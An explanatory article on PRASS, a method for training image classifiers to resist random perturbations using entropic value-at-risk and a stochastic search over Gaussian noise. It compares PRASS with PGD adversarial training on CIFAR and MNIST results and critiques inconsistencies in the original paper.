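# PRASS: Wenjie Ruan and colleagues' method for training neural networks against probable perturbations

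## What problem is PRASS meant to solve?

PRASS (Probabilistic Risk-Averse Robust Learning with Stochastic Search) is a method for training neural networks that classify images. It is meant to make errors improbable when random disturbances, such as sensor noise, alter the image. Tianle Zhang, Yanghao Zhang, Ronghui Mu, Jiaxu Liu and Wenjie Ruan of the University of Liverpool and Jonathan Fieldsend of the University of Exeter presented the method in *PRASS* at the 2024 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). Ruan is the corresponding author.

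### Adversarial examples

An image classifier takes in a list of pixel values and returns a label. Researchers have known since about 2013 that a neural network can mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly if many of the pixels are changed by amounts too small for a person to notice. Someone can find such changes by working out how the network's output depends on each pixel. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated this as a security problem because classifiers were already moving into face recognition, malware detection and autonomous cars.

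Here x is the image, y is its correct label, and δ is the change, or perturbation, that someone or something adds to x. The set Δ contains the perturbations that count as small, usually those that change each pixel by at most ε. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, Ruan and colleagues set ε to 8/255, which is eight steps on the 255-step scale of pixel brightness.

Harmful perturbations of this size exist around almost every image, but they are rare among all the perturbations in Δ. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) report that an ordinary network correctly labelled 94 percent of clean CIFAR-10 test images, 91 percent after random noise was added, and about 1 percent under a deliberate attack with the same budget ε as the noise. PRASS is motivated by this gap between accuracy under random noise and accuracy under attack.

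### Average loss and worst-case loss

Ordinary training looks for the network f with the smallest average loss:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f(x),y)\big]$$

The loss L grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. Developers cannot average the loss over every image the network might encounter, so they minimise its average over the training examples, which is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The formula does not include the perturbation δ, so a network can achieve a very low average loss even if every training image has a slightly perturbed version that the network misclassifies.

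Adversarial training puts the harmful neighbour into the objective:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(f(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum trains the network to withstand it. Finding the true maximum is too hard for a large network, so developers approximate it, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD):

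$$\delta^{t+1}=\Pi\big(\delta^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x+\delta^{t}),y))\big)$$

PGD typically begins at a random point in Δ. The gradient shows, for each pixel, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The algorithm changes every pixel by a small amount α, whichever way increases the loss, and the projection Π brings any pixel that has left its allowed range back into it. After several rounds, the training procedure updates the network on x + δ as though it were an ordinary example.

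This goal is attractive because if the loss is low at its true maximum, no perturbation in Δ fools the network on that image. PGD finds only a local peak of the loss, so a low loss there doesn't guarantee that every perturbation fails. Mądry and colleagues investigated this problem by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks had very similar losses, and they conjectured that no attacker relying on gradients would find much higher ones.

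Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. Robey and colleagues attribute this to its use of the maximum loss over perturbations, which does not reflect how common the harmful ones are. An image with one harmful perturbation in a billion can have the same loss as an image on which half of all perturbations cause an error, and training will move the network's decision boundary to remove the errors in either case.

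### Robustness to most perturbations

Robey, Chamon, Pappas and Hassani proposed a goal between the two. It needs a probability distribution over Δ, for instance the uniform one, and a tolerance γ, the share of random perturbations on which one is prepared to accept failure. (They write ρ for the tolerance.) An image counts against the network only if errors are more common than that:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\mathbb{P}_{\delta}\big[f(x+\delta)\neq y\big]>\gamma\,\Big]$$

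The inner expression is the probability of an error around one image. Its complement, the probability that the prediction stays correct, is the image's probabilistic robustness. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) still uses this definition and credits it to 2018 work by Webb and colleagues.

Counting errors gives a training algorithm no slope to follow, so Robey and colleagues restated the goal for a general loss. They defined the γ-essential supremum, the smallest loss level that at most a fraction γ of perturbations exceed:

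$$\gamma\text{-}\mathrm{ess\,sup}_{\delta}\; L(f(x+\delta),y)=\inf\big\{u:\ \mathbb{P}_{\delta}[L(f(x+\delta),y)>u]\le\gamma\big\}$$

A sample makes this concrete. Draw 1,000 random perturbations of one image, compute the loss on each and sort the results. With γ = 0.01, strike out the ten largest losses; the largest one left is the estimate. With γ = 0 nothing goes except perturbations of zero probability, which brings the measure back almost to the worst case. With γ = 0.5 it is the median loss. The third training goal is then

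$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\gamma\text{-}\mathrm{ess\,sup}_{\delta}\; L(f(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

This quantity is hard to minimise directly, and it does not depend on the size of the discarded losses. PRASS therefore trains the network to minimise an upper bound on it, the entropic value-at-risk. It also searches for a harmful distribution of perturbations instead of fixing one in advance.

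Other fields tolerated rare failures long before the idea was applied to neural networks. Robey and colleagues point to chance-constrained optimisation, which operations researchers have used since the 1950s for problems whose constraints must hold with high probability, and to similar methods in control theory. The premise in both fields is that a few rare events account for most of the performance lost by planning for the worst case.

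They prove that premise for one simple model. Two classes of points form round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, a linear classifier separates them, and perturbations are drawn uniformly from a ball of radius ε. If the classifier must withstand every perturbation, its error stays a fixed amount above the best achievable clean error, however large d becomes. If it may fail on a fixed fraction of perturbations, however small, the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. This is because a random perturbation in many dimensions is nearly at right angles to the direction that leads across the boundary, so it typically moves a point only about ε/√d in that direction, while a worst-case perturbation moves it the full ε.

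Real images don't follow Gaussian distributions and deep networks are not linear, so the size of the saving on real data has to be measured by experiment. Protection against random perturbations is also easy to achieve here because it requires only a small margin, which an attacker who can use the full ε can cross.

### The case for random noise

Zhang and colleagues point out that weather, signal loss and electromagnetic interference corrupt the inputs an autonomous system takes from onboard sensors, GPS and communication with its surroundings. Nobody selects these corruptions to do harm. The network has to cope with them, but they think some risk will typically be acceptable, and that complete immunity to adversarial examples might be "unrealistic or even excessive".

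Wang, Webb and Rainforth had already made this argument in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019), with the same example of imperfect sensors in self-driving cars. The reference list on IJCAI's page for *PRASS* (2024) does not include their work. Also in 2019, Mangal, Nori and Orso argued in *Robustness of Neural Networks* that when there is no adversary, only inputs likely to arise in the real world matter.

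Wang and colleagues give the example of a network that reads medical scans. It withstands every allowed perturbation on 80 percent of them, but random noise from the scanner often fools it on the other 20 percent. This network looks strong by the adversarial measure, but they would prefer one that withstands 95 percent of random perturbations overall, even if an attacker could break it on many more scans. The remaining 5 percent of failures could be spread thinly over all patients or concentrated on a few. An overall average doesn't distinguish these cases, but a tolerance applied to each image, as in Robey and colleagues' goal, does.

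Zhang and colleagues support the claim that some risk is acceptable by citing ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, which offers guidance to the committees that write technical standards. The sentence they quote does not appear in the Guide, though its substance does. ISO/IEC state that all products and systems carry some residual risk, and define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. But they also define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and γ covers only the probability, so confusing two breeds of dog counts the same as missing a pedestrian. The Guide also sets no number for tolerable risk, which depends on the product, its use and the current values of society. Zhang and colleagues therefore need another justification for the tolerances of 1 and 10 percent that they train with.

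Their other argument is that worst-case training generalises poorly from training images to new ones. They cite, among other evidence, *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), in which Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10 until it fitted the training set even under attack. On test images, its accuracy was about 87 percent without an attack and 47 percent under attack, the latter about 50 points lower than on the training set. Schmidt and colleagues also proved, for a simple Gaussian model, that one example can be enough for ordinary classification, while robust classification needs a number of examples that grows roughly with √d, where d is the dimension of the data, whatever the learning algorithm.

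That is a difficulty for adversarial training, but it supports PRASS less directly than it seems to. Schmidt and colleagues found only a small gap on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, so the problem varies with the data, and the title of their paper suggests a remedy, which is more training data. A network can also lose much of its resistance to attack on new images and still handle random noise well, so if noise is the threat, training methods have to be compared on their accuracy under noise.

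### Rain and stickers

Take a car's camera in the rain. Drops and streaks obscure parts of a stop sign, and the pattern changes from moment to moment without any regard to which network is reading the image. Suppose that one pattern in a thousand causes a misreading. At 30 frames a second that is about two bad frames a minute, and the car's software can check each frame against its neighbours. An engineer here needs to know the share of harmful patterns. Giving up clean accuracy to remove every last one would probably make the car worse at reading signs. (This assumes that the patterns do keep changing. A drop that sits on the lens can spoil a long run of frames together. The tolerance matters too: at γ = 0.01 the same camera could produce 18 bad frames a minute.)

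Now suppose that someone with a copy of the network designs a sticker for the sign. They search for the one pattern in a thousand that works, and if it survives changes of angle and light, the car misreads the sign on every approach. The 999 harmless patterns offer no protection against this attacker, so the worst-case goal addresses whether any harmful perturbation exists within reach. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, likewise assigns worst-case robustness to security and malicious settings, and probabilistic robustness to safety and reliability, where it is enough to keep the risk below an acceptable threshold.

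The example of rain also shows a wide gap between the problem that motivates PRASS and the one its mathematics addresses. In the colour-image experiments, Δ allows each pixel to change by up to 8/255, and the perturbations come from Gaussian distributions. A raindrop distorts whole patches of an image by much more than that. Wang and colleagues found that training against one noise distribution carried over well to others, so the training noise may not need to match real perturbations exactly. Still, low error under faint pixel noise does not show that a network will have low error in a storm.

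Zhang and colleagues write that their framework "does not seek to replace adversarial risk", and they do not offer it as a way to learn adversarially robust networks. They present it as more appropriate "in some scenarios", namely those where perturbations arise by chance. They expected networks trained with PRASS to do badly under deliberate attack, and the networks did. A developer who has to worry about deliberate attacks, such as stickers, as well as chance perturbations, such as rain, needs another defence alongside PRASS.

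## How does PRASS measure risk and train against it?

PRASS minimises the entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) of the loss instead of its γ-essential supremum, and trains the network on noise that is more harmful than ordinary noise.

### Why PRASS does not minimise value-at-risk

Let L be the network's loss on one image after a random perturbation. People in finance call the γ-essential supremum of L the value-at-risk (VaR). Suppose that 5 percent of perturbations produce a loss of 3, the rest produce a loss of 0, and the tolerance γ is 0.1. The VaR is then 0, because no more than 10 percent of perturbations produce a loss above 0. It would still be 0 if the harmful perturbations produced losses of 300, so an algorithm that minimises VaR would not correct them. With a harmful loss of 3, the VaR jumps from 0 to 3 once more than 10 percent of perturbations are harmful.

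Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, describe VaR as usually non-smooth and non-convex, which makes it very hard to minimize. Sampling makes this harder because the estimate is just one of the sampled losses. The gradient therefore comes from a single perturbation, and which perturbation that is can change with a slight change in the network or a fresh sample.

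A common substitute is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction γ of perturbations:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\gamma(L)=\inf_{u}\Big\{u+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(L-u,\,0)]}{\gamma}\Big\}$$

In the example, half of the worst 10 percent have a loss of 3 and half have a loss of 0, so the CVaR is 1.5. (Zhang and colleagues also define CVaR as the average of all losses at or above the VaR. That works for continuous distributions, but here it would include every perturbation and give 0.15.) Unlike VaR, CVaR depends on the size of the worst losses. But it uses only the tail, so with 100 samples and γ = 0.01, one perturbation determines the estimate.

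### Deriving EVaR

EVaR comes from Chernoff's inequality, a standard way to bound the probability of a large value. Take any positive number ζ, the tilt. The loss L reaches a level u exactly when e^(ζL) reaches e^(ζu). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level, so

$$\mathbb{P}[L\ge u]\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{\zeta L}]}{e^{\zeta u}}$$

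Setting the right-hand side equal to γ and solving for u gives a level that the loss reaches with probability at most γ. Every ζ gives such a level, and EVaR is the lowest of them:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\gamma(L)=\inf_{\zeta>0}\;\frac{1}{\zeta}\ln\!\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{\zeta L}]}{\gamma}\right)$$

The measures always fall in the same order:

$$\mathrm{VaR}\le\mathrm{CVaR}\le\mathrm{EVaR}\le\max L$$

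CVaR and EVaR are each the largest average loss that can result from reweighting the perturbations, making some more probable and others less, within a limit. For CVaR, no perturbation's probability can grow by more than a factor of 1/γ. For EVaR, the relative entropy, a measure of how far the new distribution departs from the old one, can be at most ln(1/γ). Every reweighting that meets CVaR's limit also meets EVaR's, so EVaR is at least as large as CVaR. Neither can exceed the maximum loss, because both are averages.

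For the example, with γ = 0.1, the lowest value of the EVaR formula is about 2.66, at ζ ≈ 1.66.

| Measure | Value | Weight on the harmful 5 percent of perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.15 | 5% |
| VaR | 0 | 0% |
| CVaR | 1.5 | 50% |
| EVaR | 2.66 | 89% |
| Maximum | 3 | 100% |

Each value is the loss of 3 multiplied by the weight in the last column. At this tolerance, EVaR is much closer to the worst case than to the average, even though its definition involves every perturbation.

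Zhang and colleagues prefer EVaR to CVaR because EVaR uses the whole loss distribution. This benefit seems small in the example, where the harmless 95 percent of perturbations share 11 percent of the weight and have no loss to reduce. EVaR's smoothness is probably more useful, because its weights change gradually as the losses change, while a perturbation can drop out of CVaR's tail altogether.

They also correctly call EVaR the tightest upper bound on VaR that Chernoff's inequality yields. But CVaR is tighter, and Li and colleagues derived a second bound, for losses with a known minimum, that is never looser than EVaR. In the example, this second bound is 0, the same as VaR. A perfectly tight bound would have VaR's problem of leaving training nothing to correct, so tightness is a weak reason to choose a training objective.

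### An inconsistency over γ

The paper defines EVaR with γ in the denominator, as above. It writes the training objective as EVaR with the subscript 1−γ, so equation 11 has 1−γ in the denominator. Theorem 1, on generalisation, has γ in the denominator again.

The cause seems to be a mixture of two conventions. Li and colleagues write the subscript as one minus the tolerated fraction and divide by the fraction. In *Risk-Averse Stochastic Shortest Path Planning* (2021), the subscript is the fraction, and values near zero mean more caution. Zhang and colleagues use the second convention to define EVaR and the first to write their objective. They also state that the risk approaches the maximum loss as γ approaches zero, which is true only if the divisor is γ, so they almost certainly meant to divide by γ.

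In the example, dividing by 0.9 instead of 0.1 lowers the result from 2.66 to about 0.53 (at ζ ≈ 0.47), which is below the CVaR of 1.5. The result can also fall below the VaR. If 15 percent of perturbations were harmful, the VaR would be 3, but the formula with 0.9 would give about 1.0.

Whether the slip affects training depends on how the program chooses ζ. For a fixed ζ and M sampled perturbations, the gradient with respect to the network's parameters θ is

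$$\nabla_\theta=\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\,\nabla_\theta L_m,\qquad w_m=\frac{e^{\zeta L_m}}{\sum_{j} e^{\zeta L_j}}$$

The training objective omits the divisor because it only adds a constant. Training with γ = 0.01 and with γ = 0.1 would therefore be identical at the same ζ. The tolerance affects training only through the choice of ζ, which sets how much more large losses count than small ones. At ζ = 1.66, a perturbation with a loss of 3 counts about 145 times as much as one with no loss. At ζ = 0.47, it counts about four times as much.

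If the program searched for the best ζ with 1−γ as the divisor, a smaller tolerance γ would train a less cautious network, although it is meant to be stricter. Dividing by 0.99 (γ = 0.01) gives a result closer to the mean than dividing by 0.9 (γ = 0.1).

The paper describes minimising an expression over ζ inside each training step. The expression is convex in 1/ζ, not in ζ as the paper states. In the example it rises from 2.66 at ζ = 1.66 to 2.77 at ζ = 3 and 2.93 at ζ = 10, then levels off towards 3, and a convex function cannot level off after it has started to rise. Convexity in 1/ζ still rules out false minima, so a simple search over one number is enough. But Theorem 1 and the formula for updating the noise distribution both treat ζ as given, and the proceedings text gives neither a value nor a rule for choosing it.

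### Tilted losses with a fixed ζ

With ζ fixed, PRASS's risk score is a tilted loss, up to a constant. Li and colleagues use tilted losses in a method called tilted empirical risk minimisation (TERM), which replaces the average loss over N training examples with

$$\frac{1}{t}\ln\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{tL_i}\Big)$$

The developer chooses the tilt t. Values near zero give the ordinary average, large positive values approach the maximum, and negative values reduce the influence of outliers, which helps when some labels are wrong. TERM tilts across training examples, so a difficult image counts for more than an easy one, whereas PRASS tilts across perturbations of the same image and then takes a plain average over images.

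Robey and colleagues discuss a tilted loss over perturbations as an earlier alternative to adversarial training. They object that the tilt t is hard to choose because it has no clear relationship to robustness. EVaR provides that relationship, since Li and colleagues show that minimising EVaR amounts to TERM with a tilt determined by the tolerated fraction. PRASS has this advantage only if it optimises ζ. A drawback is that a strict tolerance tends to require a large tilt, and Li and colleagues' convergence results require smaller gradient steps as the tilt grows.

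### Searching for a harmful distribution

Everything so far assumes a fixed distribution of perturbations. PRASS replaces it with the most harmful distribution p in a family P:

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{p\in P}\mathrm{EVaR}_\gamma\big(L(f(x+\delta),y)\big)\Big],\qquad \delta\sim p$$

For a given ζ, the distribution with the highest EVaR is the one with the highest average of e^(ζL), so the search can maximise that average. (Zhang and colleagues take the supremum over p inside the infimum over ζ and call the two forms equivalent. For a family of Gaussians the second form is in general only an upper bound on the first.)

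They do this with adaptive stochastic search, a method from Zhou and Hu's *Gradient-Based Adaptive Stochastic Search for Non-Differentiable Optimization* (2013) for functions that one can evaluate but not differentiate. The algorithm draws many candidates from a probability distribution, scores them, and adjusts the distribution's parameters to favour those with high scores. Even if the function has jumps, its average under the distribution usually changes smoothly with those parameters, so gradient ascent can work on them.

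A shape function S turns the scores into positive weights. It must never decrease as the score rises, and it controls how much the search favours the best candidates. PRASS draws its perturbations from a Gaussian. If the covariance is fixed and the same for every pixel, the general formula reduces to an update of the Gaussian's mean μ:

$$\mu\leftarrow\mu+\alpha\Big(\sum_{m=1}^{M}v_m\delta_m-\mu\Big),\qquad v_m=\frac{S(e^{\zeta L_m})}{\sum_j S(e^{\zeta L_j})}$$

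The step size α here absorbs the variance. The new mean lies between the old mean and a weighted average of the sampled perturbations.

In a one-pixel example, μ = 0, ζ = 1 and the scores are not reshaped, so S(y) = y. Four samples change the pixel by −3, −1, +2 and +4 brightness steps, giving losses of 0, 0, 1 and 3. The exponential weights are in the ratio 1 : 1 : 2.7 : 20.1, so the weighted average change is about 3.3, compared with a plain average of 0.5. With α = 0.5, the mean moves to about 1.65, so the next samples will tend to brighten the pixel. PRASS makes the same calculation for all pixels together, with one weight for each sampled perturbation.

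Wang, So and colleagues used a fixed-variance Gaussian in this way in *Adaptive Risk Sensitive Model Predictive Control with Stochastic Search* (2020) to find low-risk controls for a simulated pendulum and quadcopter, whereas PRASS looks for high-risk noise. They list three common shape functions. The identity, S(y) = y, gives the weights in the example above. A sigmoid mainly keeps candidates above a chosen quantile. An exponential would give one sample practically all the weight in PRASS unless a small constant scaled the scores down first, because the scores are already exponentials. At ζ = 1.66, a loss of 3 has a score of about 145, which the unscaled function would turn into e¹⁴⁵.

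The search needs only loss values, not gradients with respect to the pixels, which is its main advantage for functions without gradients. A neural network does have gradients, and PGD uses them at every step to adjust all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image. The stochastic search can move the mean only along combinations of the perturbations it has drawn. For example, with 20 samples a step and ten steps, it explores at most 200 of the 3,072 dimensions.

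### The full training step

For a batch of training images, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Draw M perturbations of each image from its current Gaussian.
2. Run the network on the perturbed images and compute e^(ζL) for each.
3. Move the Gaussian's parameters towards the perturbations with high scores. Repeat from the first step until the search has made K updates.
4. Draw perturbations from the resulting Gaussian and estimate EVaR by replacing the expectation with an average over the samples:

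$$\widehat{\mathrm{EVaR}}=\frac{1}{\zeta}\ln\Big(\frac{1}{\gamma M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}e^{\zeta L_m}\Big)$$

5. Average the estimates over the batch and update the network by gradient descent.

M affects what the network learns as well as the running time. If 5 percent of perturbations are harmful and M is 20, about 36 percent of the samples contain no harmful perturbations, so the network learns nothing about the problem from them. The search reduces this risk by making harmful perturbations more common. The logarithm also makes the estimate too low on average for any fixed ζ, and the error is larger when M is small.

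Anyone reproducing PRASS from the published text would have to guess several details. Zhang and colleagues leave the algorithm listing and full settings to appendices that the proceedings PDF does not include, and they give no link to code. The published text has no values for M, K, α or the covariance, and does not name the shape function they used. They write that PRASS takes K steps to solve the inner problem, but also that it updates the distribution "on an epoch basis", an epoch being one pass through the training data. They also require every perturbation to lie in Δ. A Gaussian always gives some probability to points outside Δ, and they do not explain whether the program clips such points or draws again.

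### Why the Gaussian family matters

PRASS differs from adversarial training only because it restricts P, the set of distributions it searches. If P contained every distribution on Δ, the most harmful one would put all its probability on the worst perturbation. The loss would then be constant, so its VaR, CVaR and EVaR would all equal the maximum loss. The tolerance γ would have no effect, and the objective would be the same as in adversarial training.

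Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, dealt with the same collapse. Their method also trains a network on the most harmful distribution around each image, but it uses the average loss where PRASS uses EVaR. They added a reward for entropy, which measures how spread out the distribution is:

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p}[L(f(x+\delta),y)]+\lambda H(p)\Big]$$

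H is the entropy, and λ, which they set to 0.01, controls the size of the reward. In one version, they learn the mean and spread of a Gaussian for each image and pass its samples through a function that keeps the change to every pixel within ε. They improve the distribution with seven gradient steps of five samples each, so the search takes about five times as much computation as seven-step PGD. They compute these gradients through the network. They report that, in a method closely related to PRASS's search, gradient estimates based on loss values alone have much higher variance.

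The proceedings text on PRASS mentions no entropy reward, so the spread of the perturbations depends on the covariance. If it is fixed, the Gaussian can move towards harmful perturbations but cannot shrink onto one of them. A very small covariance would make PRASS resemble adversarial training with a weak attack. With a large one, the noise could outweigh any movement of the mean, making PRASS close to training on ordinary random noise. If the program learns the covariance as well, the search would tend to shrink it, since Zhou and Hu designed their method to concentrate on the best solutions.

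The two methods also produce networks that differ greatly in how well they withstand attacks. On CIFAR-10, Dong and colleagues' version with a learned Gaussian kept 50.6 percent accuracy under a set of strong attacks, compared with 48.3 percent for PGD training. PRASS networks do badly under attack, even though EVaR puts more weight on harmful perturbations than an average does. This suggests that PRASS's search finds much milder noise, either because the mean moves too little or because the Gaussian is too wide. In the proceedings paper, Zhang and colleagues don't report a run without the search, which would show how much it adds to EVaR alone.

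## What does PRASS gain and lose in accuracy and robustness?

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, PRASS was more accurate on clean and noisy colour photographs than any other method they tried, but it gave almost no protection against attacks. Later results suggest that a method that requires much less computation may do as well against noise.

### Results on three sets of images

Zhang and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The two CIFAR datasets contain small colour photographs, sorted into 10 classes in CIFAR-10 and 100 in CIFAR-100. For the photographs they used ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, and let each pixel change by up to 8/255 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. For the MNIST digits they used a small network and a much larger limit of 0.3.

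To measure adversarial accuracy, they ran a 20-step PGD attack on every test image. For probabilistic accuracy, they drew 200 random perturbations of each image and required the share of errors to stay below γ. At γ = 0.1, a network could therefore get up to 19 of the 200 wrong. These are their CIFAR-10 results, in percent:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Probabilistic accuracy (γ = 0.1) |
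|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ERM) | 91.58 | 0.03 | 85.73 |
| PGD | 80.32 | 44.49 | 79.24 |
| Robey and colleagues (γ = 0.1) | 90.00 | 0.02 | 84.12 |
| PRASS (γ = 0.1) | 92.21 | 4.27 | 90.51 |

On CIFAR-100, PRASS reached 70.1 percent clean accuracy, compared with 65.5 percent for ordinary training. Its probabilistic accuracy was 65.1 percent, compared with 50.1 percent for ordinary training and 61.5 percent for Robey and colleagues' method. The methods differed little on MNIST, where all ten networks scored between 96.4 and 98.9 percent at γ = 0.1.

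The tolerance γ used in training made little difference. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with γ = 0.01 instead of 0.1 had a clean accuracy of 91.99 percent and a probabilistic accuracy of 89.95 percent. This fits the earlier observation that γ affects training only through the tilt ζ.

The paper contains some reporting errors. Its text gives PRASS's lead over ordinary training in clean accuracy as "around 1% and 50%" on the two sets of photographs, but the results show leads of 0.6 and 4.5 points. A separate comparison of training and test images lists the ordinary CIFAR-100 network at 50.11 percent for γ = 0.01 and 45.30 percent for γ = 0.1, but raising γ loosens the tolerance and can't lower the score. The main results list 50.11 percent for γ = 0.1 and 45.30 percent for γ = 0.05, so the main results are the ones to use. They give one figure for each method, with no range over repeated runs,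 which makes differences of half a point hard to interpret.

### From training images to new ones

To support their argument that worst-case training generalises poorly, Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem about EVaR. Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and c, and a change in the network's output changes the loss by at most Γ times as much. Then, with N training images and a fixed ζ, the following holds for every network in the family with probability at least 1 − η:

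$$r-\hat r\;\le\;\frac{2e^{\zeta(c+\Gamma)}}{\zeta}\,R\;+\;3e^{c\zeta}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{2N}}$$

Here r is the average EVaR over all the images the network might receive, and r̂ is the estimate from the training images. R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well networks in the family can fit random labels. If they can fit random labels well, then fitting the real training labels is weak evidence that they will do well on new images. Zhang and colleagues cite an upper bound on R that grows with the logarithm of the width of the network's widest layer. For worst-case loss, they cite a lower bound on the complexity that grows with the square root of the number of input values.

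The theorem doesn't establish the large advantage that PRASS seems to have on big images. An upper bound for one method and a lower bound for another do not show which has the larger gap. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and say only that the contrast "does suggest" a greater gap for adversarial training.

The constants also grow exponentially in ζ. For the earlier example's values, ζ = 1.66 and a maximum loss of 3, with CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and 95 percent confidence, the second term alone is about 2.4, and the gap can never exceed 3. With Γ = 1, the factor in front of R is about 920, so even a complexity of 0.001 pushes the bound above 3 and makes it useless.

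The theorem also does not cover the search for harmful noise. It applies to EVaR under a fixed distribution of perturbations, whereas PRASS takes a maximum over distributions. Worst-case training is hard to analyse because its objective also contains a maximum.

The measured gaps between training and test accuracy are better evidence. On CIFAR-10, PRASS's probabilistic accuracy at γ = 0.1 fell from 98.0 percent on training images to 90.5 percent on test images, a gap of 7.5 points. PGD's fell from 94.5 to 79.2 percent, a gap of about 15 points, and ordinary training had a gap of 6.6. PGD's clean accuracy also fell by about 15 points, so nearly all of its gap in probabilistic accuracy comes from test images that it misclassifies even without noise. Zhang and colleagues describe a gap of about 8 points for PRASS and nearly 30 for PGD, but the PGD figure is its drop in adversarial accuracy.

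### Does adversarial training help against noise?

Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results contradict their general conclusion that adversarial training methods "do not contribute positively to improving probabilistic robustness". At γ = 0.05, PGD reached 50.1 percent and ordinary training 45.3 percent, even though PGD's clean accuracy was 14 points lower. Their CIFAR-10 results are consistent with the conclusion, as PGD scored 6.5 points below ordinary training.

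Probabilistic accuracy measures a network's ability both to recognise the clean image and to keep the right answer when noise is added. Dividing it by clean accuracy roughly isolates the second ability. On CIFAR-10 at γ = 0.1, this ratio is about 98.7 percent for PGD, 98.2 percent for PRASS and 93.6 percent for ordinary training. On CIFAR-100 it is 97 percent for PGD, 93 percent for PRASS and 76 percent for ordinary training.

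These ratios, taken from the published tables, are approximate because a network can misclassify a clean image and still classify most noisy copies of it correctly. But they are clear enough to show that adversarial training makes predictions more stable under noise. PRASS's 11-point lead over PGD on CIFAR-10 comes from its higher clean accuracy, while its lead over ordinary training comes mostly from stability.

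*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which Ruan co-authored, examined the question on a much larger scale. Its first author is Yi Zhang of the University of Warwick, not Tianle Zhang, who led the work on PRASS. *PRBench* compared 229 networks across seven image datasets and 13 training methods. Its scores count only images that a network classifies correctly without noise, so they measure stability alone.

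Adversarial training came out ahead in tests with random noise. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with uniform noise of up to 0.03 per pixel, about the limit used in training, networks trained adversarially with PGD kept the right answer on 99.6 percent of perturbations, against 97.6 percent for ordinary networks. With noise of up to 0.1, PGD networks scored 96.6 percent, Robey and colleagues' method 78.6 percent, and ordinary networks 61.7 percent.

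Yi Zhang and colleagues found that methods that train on random noise, which they call risk-based, kept more clean accuracy and had smaller gaps between scores on training and test images. However, they list a gap of 11.4 points for PGD at the 0.03 limit, although its test score of 99.6 percent allows a gap of at most 0.4. The gaps therefore probably include images that the network misclassifies without noise. If so, they again largely measure clean accuracy.

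From these results they propose a "bold hypothesis": developers may have little practical need for training methods specifically for noise, because strong adversarial training already makes networks robust to it. They narrow this considerably in the appendix, where they say they do not consider such methods "universally obsolete", tie the hypothesis to their own evaluation setting, and ask others to test it. They would put future effort into versatile adversarial training that also protects clean accuracy.

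### What a user facing only noise would choose

Someone whose camera faces rain and sensor noise, but no attackers, needs a network that recognises images correctly as well as one that stays stable. Leaving out misclassified images hides failures of recognition. Yi Zhang and colleagues defend the omission by arguing that a network that is "robustly wrong" deserves no credit. PRASS's definition already gives such a network no credit, because an image counts as a success only if noisy copies receive the correct label. Leaving out images that the network gets wrong throughout therefore removes a penalty from networks with low clean accuracy.

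Multiplying clean accuracy by stability restores the penalty for lower clean accuracy. The table does this for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using the figures in *PRBench*. At the 0.03 limit, stability is the share of correctly classified images that meet a tolerance of 0.1. At the 0.1 limit, it is the average share of perturbations that leave the answer correct. All figures are percentages.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Stability, noise up to 0.03 | Product | Stability, noise up to 0.1 | Product |
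|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 95.04 | 90 | 61.65 | 58 |
| Uniform noise added | 94.17 | 97.78 | 92 | 82.32 | 78 |
| Robey and colleagues | 89.91 | 96.63 | 87 | 78.62 | 71 |
| PGD | 83.83 | 99.05 | 83 | 96.59 | 81 |

PGD does worst of the four methods when the noise is faint, 7 points below even ordinary training, but best when the noise is three times as strong. The best method therefore depends on the strength of the noise, and losing 11 points of clean accuracy may be acceptable if a network has to cope with noise well beyond its training limit.

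Even that advantage for PGD disappears against a network that Yi Zhang and colleagues trained on Gaussian noise. Its clean accuracy was 93.3 percent, and its stability under uniform noise of up to 0.1 was 92.1 percent. The product is 86 percent, 5 points above PGD's. Training on their Gaussian noise probably helps more than training on their uniform noise because it disturbs an ordinary network more at the same limit.

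Results for ViT-Large, the largest network they tested on CIFAR-10, show the same pattern. ViT-Large is a transformer that had already been trained on other images. At the 0.1 limit, the product is about 91 percent for ordinary training, 93 percent for added uniform noise and 86 percent for PGD. The network is stable enough with ordinary training that PGD's loss of clean accuracy outweighs its benefit.

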